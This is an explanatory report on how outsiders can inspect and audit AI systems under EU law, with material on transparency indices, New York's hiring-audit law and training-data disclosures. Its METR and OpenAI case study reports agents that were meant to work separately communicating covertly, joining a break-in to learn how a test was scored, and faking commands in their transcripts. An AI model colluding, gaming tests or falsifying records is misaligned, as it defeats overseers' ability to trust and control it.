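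In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. The decision was not a full endorsement, since the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) two days later. The general rules may also change, as the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of the open-technology group OpenForum Europe.

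## Who may inspect a deployed model, and how much access do they get?

An outsider who wants to check the software company's claims needs access to the credit-scoring system or the records behind it, whatever standard the company follows. The authority that supervises the bank has wide legal powers to get that access. An equality body must go through the authority, and a private auditor sees what the company agrees to show. The applicant who was refused credit can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but the Act gives them no right to inspect the system.

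### Levels of access

The argument that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took three levels of access from software testing and added a category for company records:

- **Black-box access:** the examiner can only send inputs and look at the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the examiner also sees some of what happens inside, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words.
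- **White-box access:** the examiner can see and use everything inside the model, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the examiner can read the company's records, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

For the credit system, they might work like this:

| Access | What an examiner can do | What that could establish |
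|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit invented applicants and change one detail at a time | Whether the score changes when only the postcode does |
| Partial internals | See the estimated risk of default behind each score | How close a refused applicant came to the threshold |
| Full weights | Trace how the model combines its inputs | Whether the model infers ethnic origin from other facts |
| Company records | Read the training data and old test reports | Whether the company knew of a weakness before the sale |

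Company records contain information that an examiner can't get from the weights. An examiner with every weight in the credit model still couldn't tell where the loan histories came from. For many of the Act's duties, such as those on training data, the records matter more than the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system. It adds that queries are easy for an examiner to repeat, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the examiner queries the same version that the bank uses, with the same settings.

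The main weakness of testing a model by querying it is that there can be too many possible inputs to try. A model with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has $10^{20}$ combinations of values, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years. Examiners therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they can miss rare failures. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

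An examiner with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating gradients. If $f(x)$ is the score for applicant $x$, the gradient shows how fast the score changes with each input. Without the weights, the examiner can estimate the effect of input $i$ as

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $h e_i$ is a small change to that input alone. For a credit model with 100 numerical inputs, this takes 101 queries per applicant, which is tedious but feasible. It is much harder for a language model, because words don't change in small steps and a bank statement contains a lot of them. The case for full access is therefore stronger for the language model that reads the statements than for the credit model.

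Access to the weights also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Auditors use it to find out whether a model still has a harmful ability that its safety training has suppressed.

Some developers have resisted deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google had a point about code, since the program that trains a neural network may be short and fairly generic, but that is a reason to ask for the weights and data as well.

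Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence if it comes from a week of queries than if it comes from a review of the training data.

### What national authorities can demand

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority for AI systems that banks use to provide financial services is normally the national financial supervisor. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows Article 74(6) with the 2026 changes.

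Under Article 74(12), the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. This access is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks. Where appropriate, the authority can have remote access, for example through an API.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and Article 74(13) sets two conditions:

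- the authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- it has exhausted the tests and checks it could do with the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

If the technical file and the data already show that a credit model discriminates, the authority doesn't need to see the code and probably has no right to. A company whose technical file contains little detail is therefore more likely to have to give the authority access to its code.

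Neither paragraph mentions the model's weights, although they determine the score in a neural network. The Act's Annex VII lets notified bodies examine a trained model and its parameters, including the weights, if all other reasonable means have failed. To get the weights, an authority would probably rely on the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lets it demand technical information about a product. The regulation also lets authorities inspect without notice and buy samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do both remotely.

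For the language model, the supervisor has to go through the AI Office. Once the supervisor has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself, it can send a reasoned request to the Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant.

As with registration, these powers formally apply already, but there will be no high-risk systems to use them on until December 2027.

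### Equality bodies and other guardians of rights

Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body that investigates discrimination in lending. Under the 2024 text, these bodies could request a provider's documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026 they must ask the authority, which obtains the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary and passes it on.

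In the loan case, the change makes the equality body depend on a financial supervisor whose main concern may be the health of the bank. The supervisor must respond "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline. The European Union describes the change as a clarification meant to strengthen cooperation. The recitals preserve any power these bodies have under other laws to question companies directly, so an equality body with strong national powers may lose little.

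The amendment also lets these bodies request information as well as documentation, and it removes the Article's restriction to systems listed in Annex III.

If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether the system has infringed anyone's rights, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The authority must organise it within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This could be the best way to properly check the refused applicant's suspicions, since the equality body could propose the postcode test described above.

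### The AI Office's two sets of powers

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92. It can request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In either case, it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

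The 2026 amendment did not change these two Articles, but it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for certain AI systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a large AI company, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for systems in some sensitive areas, including those that financial institutions provide in connection with their services.

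| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 91 and 92 | Articles 75 and 75a |
| Papers | Documentation and further information | Documentation, datasets and, under conditions, source code |
| Testing | Access to the model, including source code | Orders for access and explanations |
| Company premises | No power to enter | Power to enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
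| Preserving evidence | No specific power | Orders to keep data and documents |

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company has concealed test results. If the results concern its chatbot, officials can visit the company's offices, copy the files and question the engineers. Articles 91 and 92 don't give them these powers if the results concern only the model behind the chatbot. In practice, many records will concern both, and a company may find it hard to separate them.

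The powers over AI systems come with more safeguards. Where national law requires a court's permission to inspect premises, the AI Office must apply for it, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Office's decisions. A company that obstructs an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

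### When the provider is its own examiner

These powers are mostly useful after a system has gone on sale. Before that, the Act requires a conformity assessment, which the software company does itself for the credit system. Under Annex VI, it checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that the design matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

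| System | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied suitable standards |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies |

Providers of biometric systems can assess their systems without a notified body only if they can apply harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements on high-risk systems. The only standard with legal effect so far covers quality management, so a provider of facial recognition software would need a notified body if the duties applied today.

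Providers assess their own systems for hiring, education and government services under the Act. Descriptions of the Act often overstate the role of outside assessors. Verma and colleagues, for example, write that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating these systems. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses under Article 43(6), but it hasn't done so. It would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

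The 2026 amendment clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor just because its product has an AI component. If the product's safety law lets the manufacturer avoid one by following harmonised standards, it still can, provided the standards or common specifications it follows also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bodies that already assess products can assess AI too if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

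A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for products. A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment, regardless of who did the original one.

According to the Act's preamble, self-assessment is a reasonable starting point because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI. This argument has some merit, since the software company has better access to its system than any outsider could get, and a notified body without the right experts might miss faults that the company's engineers would find. However, the company also has a conflict of interest, because it loses sales if its engineers find a serious fault.

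### Private audits

Developers of the most capable models face more outside testing, though much of it depends on their own commitments. Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one they have already assessed. They can also proceed without outside evaluators if they searched early and found none suitable, but they must then account for the added uncertainty in their risk assessment.

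After release, signatories must give an "adequate" number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The companies promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Evaluators get more access than ordinary customers, but they have no general right to the weights, training data or internal records, and the company chooses who they are.

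The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions covering access, independence and transparency. An evaluator can cite these conditions when a company offers poor terms, but the company can still look for another evaluator that will accept its terms.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company rather than a single model, because harm can also come from poor security, bad decisions or models that the company uses only internally. An auditor would see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. They propose four **AI Assurance Levels** (AALs), which state how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

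- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would take still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and is not feasible yet either.

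Brundage and colleagues want all developers of highly capable models to start at AAL-1 and the most advanced companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. Even a company that met this near-term goal could deceive its auditors about something important. They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, since an update can make an audit misleading within days.

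Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong. The scale is useful even to someone who doubts the need for more auditing. For example, a bank could ask its language-model supplier which level the last audit reached.

### A test case: METR and OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. OpenAI then let three researchers onto its premises for six days. Two were from the independent evaluator METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail, so the case is a good example of what an outside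 examiner can and can't learn.

OpenAI gave the team two main sets of records: a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their unedited reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI extended it twice so the team could examine more data.

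These records allowed METR to establish that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. To check how complete its evidence was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most document audits don't include a check like this, but it would be easy to copy. For example, a supervisor could take 100 of a bank's refusal letters and see how many of the applicants appear in the credit system's logs.

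The gaps were also significant:

- The team couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.
- It couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request each dataset.
- It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.
- It couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though all the cases it found were small and obvious.

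METR had extensive records but could not query the main model, which is almost the opposite of the access in a typical private audit. It could reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but it could not rerun the main model under other conditions to see whether the model would do something worse.

Some transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the team relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it deliberately. Full access to records gives an auditor less assurance when no human has time to read them.

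OpenAI also defined the period under investigation, agreed on the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report included more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR could describe the terms of the work, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it points out.

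Critics of these terms want investigators to have full editorial independence, as American air-crash investigators do. The Decoder reported that METR itself called in July for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. But without a legal duty to admit investigators, a company can refuse any whose terms it dislikes.

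### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that inspection, like publication, could expose their trade secrets. Inspection also carries a security risk, because criminals could study a stolen model to find ways around its safeguards.

The law protects companies' secrets mainly through confidentiality rules. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. Private auditors can sign agreements with similar terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

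Casper and colleagues also describe a technical way to protect weights, called "de facto white-box" access, in which an examiner can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy. A company that refuses this arrangement for fear of theft would therefore need to explain what the extra risk is. The examiner has to trust that the model on the company's computers is the one its customers use.

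Confidentiality has a cost, however. The public gets the auditor's conclusion without the evidence, so it has to rely on the auditor's independence.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose income depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and the company can shop around for a lenient one. Financial auditing has this problem, and the outside assessments that the AI Act requires would have it too. When an assessment is the AI Office's responsibility, the provider pays the notified body directly.

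Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, and that people be required to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

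Refusing payment reduces the pressure on an auditor but doesn't remove it, because the auditor can still depend on the company in other ways. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about USD 400,000 for this investigation. It also depends on good relations with developers for future access. To its credit, METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

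The 2026 amendment sets out a better arrangement for some systems. The AI Office can appoint independent auditors itself and recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules, so the company pays without choosing the auditor. This doesn't extend to the credit system, because the software company did not develop the system's language model. Any such audit would be up to the financial supervisor.

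## How much documentation do companies publish?

Most people who want to check an AI system can't see the company's internal records, so they depend on what it publishes. Researchers have measured these publications in several ways and mostly found them lacking. Large AI developers averaged 41 out of 100 on the best-known index in 2025. Legal requirements to publish don't always help much. After New York City began requiring employers to post audits of their hiring tools, researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers.

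### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked 13 companies against 100 indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator it satisfied.

| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
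| Upstream: what went into the model | 34 | Five largest sources of licensed data; computing power for the final training run; pay and location of data workers |
| Model: its properties, testing and release | 30 | Size and architecture; risk tests; overlap between training data and test questions |
| Downstream: its use and effects | 36 | Monthly users; five largest government contracts; protection for whistleblowers |

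For every indicator, the team wrote notes on what counts as enough disclosure and gave a satisfactory example. A company earns the point for disclosing the facts, even unflattering ones, so a company that reveals it pays its data workers badly gets the same point as one that reveals it pays them well.

Stanford CRFM contacted 23 companies for *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Seven wrote reports on their own practices. CRFM compiled reports on six others from public information, then used an AI agent to look for anything CRFM had missed. People reviewed everything the agent found.

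IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78 points, while the next seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand documentation before signing a contract.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

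Test results were easier to find, but outsiders often couldn't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that saw the questions in training may do well from memory.

### Why the average fell

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the team had also changed both the companies and the indicators. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore only partly right to treat the drop as a sign that companies have become more secretive.

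Most of the drop comes from changes in which companies were scored. Five companies from the 2024 edition were no longer in the index, including the one with the highest score. The four new companies scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. Among these nine, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer improved a great deal.

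Some of the remaining 6 points probably reflect harder questions, because the team raised the requirements for several indicators and added new ones, including the one on test overlap that no company satisfied. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and lose points. The scores don't show how many points each company lost this way.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025. The lack of a report may explain some of Mistral's loss, though Anthropic lost only 5 points. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Writing a report probably raises a company's score, but companies with more to show may also be more willing to write one.

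There is some direct evidence of companies becoming less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and changes to the indicators can't explain the difference.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Newer models have since replaced some of those it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so its scores may not reflect what companies publish about their current models.

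### A cheaper index with different results

The Stanford team needed a year to produce its 2025 index. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored 50 models for less than three dollars by leaving the work to language models. Their index has eight sections:

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as tests for deception and false statements | 25% |
| Critical risk, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 20% |
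| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigation | 4% |

Mamirov and colleagues say these sections have 23 subsections, but they list 36. For each subsection, the system searches the web for documentation and gives what it finds to three language models. Each model labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the system uses the majority label.

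Major developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The largest gaps were in safety. Each model could earn up to four points for information about deceptive behaviour, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 points on false statements and 116 of 200 on child safety. Some of the models were vision systems, and a deception test may make little sense for software that only labels photographs.

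xAI does very well here but came joint last in the Stanford index. The weights probably explain much of the difference. A developer could publish nothing about its training data and still score 85 per cent in the Atlas, which gives 45 per cent of the marks to risks and safety tests. In the Stanford index, 20 of the 100 indicators concern data and another nine concern computing. The two teams also looked at different versions of xAI's model. A bank that wants to know how a model behaves under attack might find the Atlas more useful, but a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles would do better with the Stanford index.

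The automated method may mark published information as absent if its search misses the document. Three language models can make the same mistake, so a majority vote isn't much protection. Mamirov and colleagues ran their system on several types of models and documents, but that doesn't show that human reviewers would choose the same labels. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents helped them find information but could not replace people.

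### What model cards leave out

Indices of large developers cover only a small part of the field. Hugging Face hosts models from many smaller developers, and a model card is often the only documentation they provide. Liang and colleagues found that only 44.2 per cent of models on the platform had a card, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

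Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, checked the contents of ten model cards against 43 requirements they took from 26 sets of ethical guidelines and several other sources. They picked five cards at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training process or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, but only one gave details of an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers write mostly about what their models can do and how reliable they are, and overlook explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

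Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages, and half came from a list of good examples, so typical cards may well be worse. But Mamirov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but only about 20 per cent mentioned interpretability. Together, the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a buyer comparing ten models may have to read all ten cards in full.

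### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. Each year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to USD 1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

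The main figure in an audit is the **impact ratio**:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

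*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the main study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job applicant might. The results were:

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
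| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Not all of the 95 per cent necessarily broke the law. Some employers don't use such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties if one gives the score slightly less weight. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

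An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or had no duty to publish, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The share of all employers in the city with a published audit could be even lower than the share in the sample, because the sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates and included some that the researchers already knew had posted audits.

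The published audits reported good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer in the city published an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and later took it down. The researchers couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

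Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The researchers calculate that an employer would pay at most USD 547,500 a year for breaking Local Law 144, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and the published audit could serve as evidence in it. If employers with bad results tend not to post them, the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

### The Comptroller's review

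The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

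The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the finding shows that a published audit can be defective but provides no information about employers that published none.

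The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed its limited enforcement on a lack of resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. An employer that never posts an audit therefore runs little risk unless an applicant complains, and applicants may not know that the employer uses such a tool.

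### Training-data summaries in the EU

In the first four months after the EU began requiring companies to publish a summary of their models' training content, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models without a meaningful summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found only four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored these four and a similar document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model without calling it a summary under the Act.

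Their method has 242 checks. A reviewer gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, important items count for more, and the results produce one score for transparency and another for usefulness:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
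| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Small developers could evidently complete the template well, so it is probably not too difficult for a company with thousands of employees. But large companies may have more to lose from completing it, for instance if they face copyright lawsuits.

A summary can get a high score without containing much information. Bria used only licensed data, and the template asks relatively little about such data. The method also ignores questions that don't apply. Bria therefore got full marks for several sections, though a photographer might learn little from the summary about which pictures the company used.

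The number of public training-content summaries rose sharply as enforcement approached. Only four providers had published one by late March, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began, although the company had released the model the previous December. By the time enforcement started, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries found and 46 models without one.

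The timing suggests that the threat of fines worked better than the duty alone. But roughly a third of summaries were missing in both of the last two counts. These shares are approximate, because one summary can cover several models and the researchers describe their list of missing summaries as preliminary.

Some of the new summaries are also incomplete or hard to find. The researchers found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. A reader can't tell whether a blank means Google didn't use that source or chose not to answer. Maynard also found a summary from xAI, which did not sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice.

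### Training-data documentation in California

Companies responded more quickly to California's AB 2013. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documentation by the time the law took effect in January 2026 or soon after. OpenAI's was short and named broad categories such as public data, data from partners and data from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said the data might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item the law lists.

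None of the three disclosures was specific enough for a writer to find out whether a company had used a particular book. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may still have complied with the law, because legislators weakened the bill after industry objected. An early version required "a description" of the datasets, but the final one requires only "a high-level summary". All three companies posted something, but two of them said little, so counting the companies that posted does not measure how much they disclosed.

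### What the counts miss

Shen and colleagues explain why outsiders would have trouble noticing a false disclosure. Someone who can only query a model can't tell whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the company paid its data workers what it says. Queries may also fail to reveal that a model trained on a book, because the model may never reproduce a passage from it. Even an examiner with a list of the training data would find it easier to confirm that the company used the listed items than to prove that the list is complete.

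Blankvoort and colleagues score "correctness" among other qualities, but a reader of a training summary can rarely check whether its list of sources is complete. By reviewing the documents again, the Comptroller's auditors found defects that the city had missed, and they didn't need access to the hiring tools to do so. However, they would have needed the underlying data to detect an invented selection rate.

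Public scores also leave out everything companies send to regulators in confidence. A developer may publish almost nothing yet have a complete technical file ready for the AI Office, or publish an attractive model card and have a poor file. The problem is greater for high-risk systems, because the Atlas uses the EU's Annex IV as a baseline but providers don't have to publish their Annex IV files. The software company in the loan example could meet every documentation duty and still get a very low score from an index that searches only the web.

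Companies can also tailor their disclosures to the indicators. When the Stanford team first asked for reports, in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information earned roughly half of their points. Much of this is a success, since the public learned things it had not known. But a company that knows the questions has less reason to disclose anything else. It can earn the point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data and leave out the sixth, even if that is the one its customers are worried about.

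## How is traceability measured?

To measure traceability, an assessor has to try to reconstruct a system's past decisions from its records. Counting published documents reveals little, because the evidence is in logs that companies keep private. The AI Act has no test for whether a reconstruction succeeds. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 12 uses the word "traceability" once and that the Act never defines it. The Act leaves the detail to a technical standard, and the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the Act.

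### The draft European definition

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, does have a definition. In the text of May 2026, which the standards distributor iTeh Standards lists as *AI trustworthiness framework*, traceability under Article 12 is the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from its automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system:

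- ran as the version that the provider placed on the market;
- stayed within its intended purpose.

For the credit system, the logs would have to show an investigator that the bank was running version 3 as sold, and that it was scoring applicants for consumer loans rather than, say, prospective tenants. Neither point requires an account of one person's refusal, so a log could meet this definition and still not help the bank when an applicant complains.

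This is a draft and may change without notice, according to its cover. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, ran until 20 August 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty begins, and the Commission would still have to review and cite the standard.

### What to log and for how long

The draft requires the provider to decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose. The provider takes the hazardous situations identified in its risk management and looks up their characteristics in a table called "Traceability levels", which pairs features of the possible harm with extra requirements for the logs. Despite the table's name, the result is a set of requirements rather than a grade, so it can't be used to rank two systems.

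The table begins with irreversible harm. If any identified situation could cause such harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it. A bank can often correct a wrongful refusal by reconsidering the application, but an applicant who needed a car to take up a new job may have lost the job for good. If the software company accepts that this harm is irreversible, keeping logs for six months will probably not be enough. Discrimination can take even longer to detect, because it may show only in a pattern across thousands of refusals. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that AI incidents often become visible only after someone has analysed the logs, so a company that deletes its logs early may never discover an incident.

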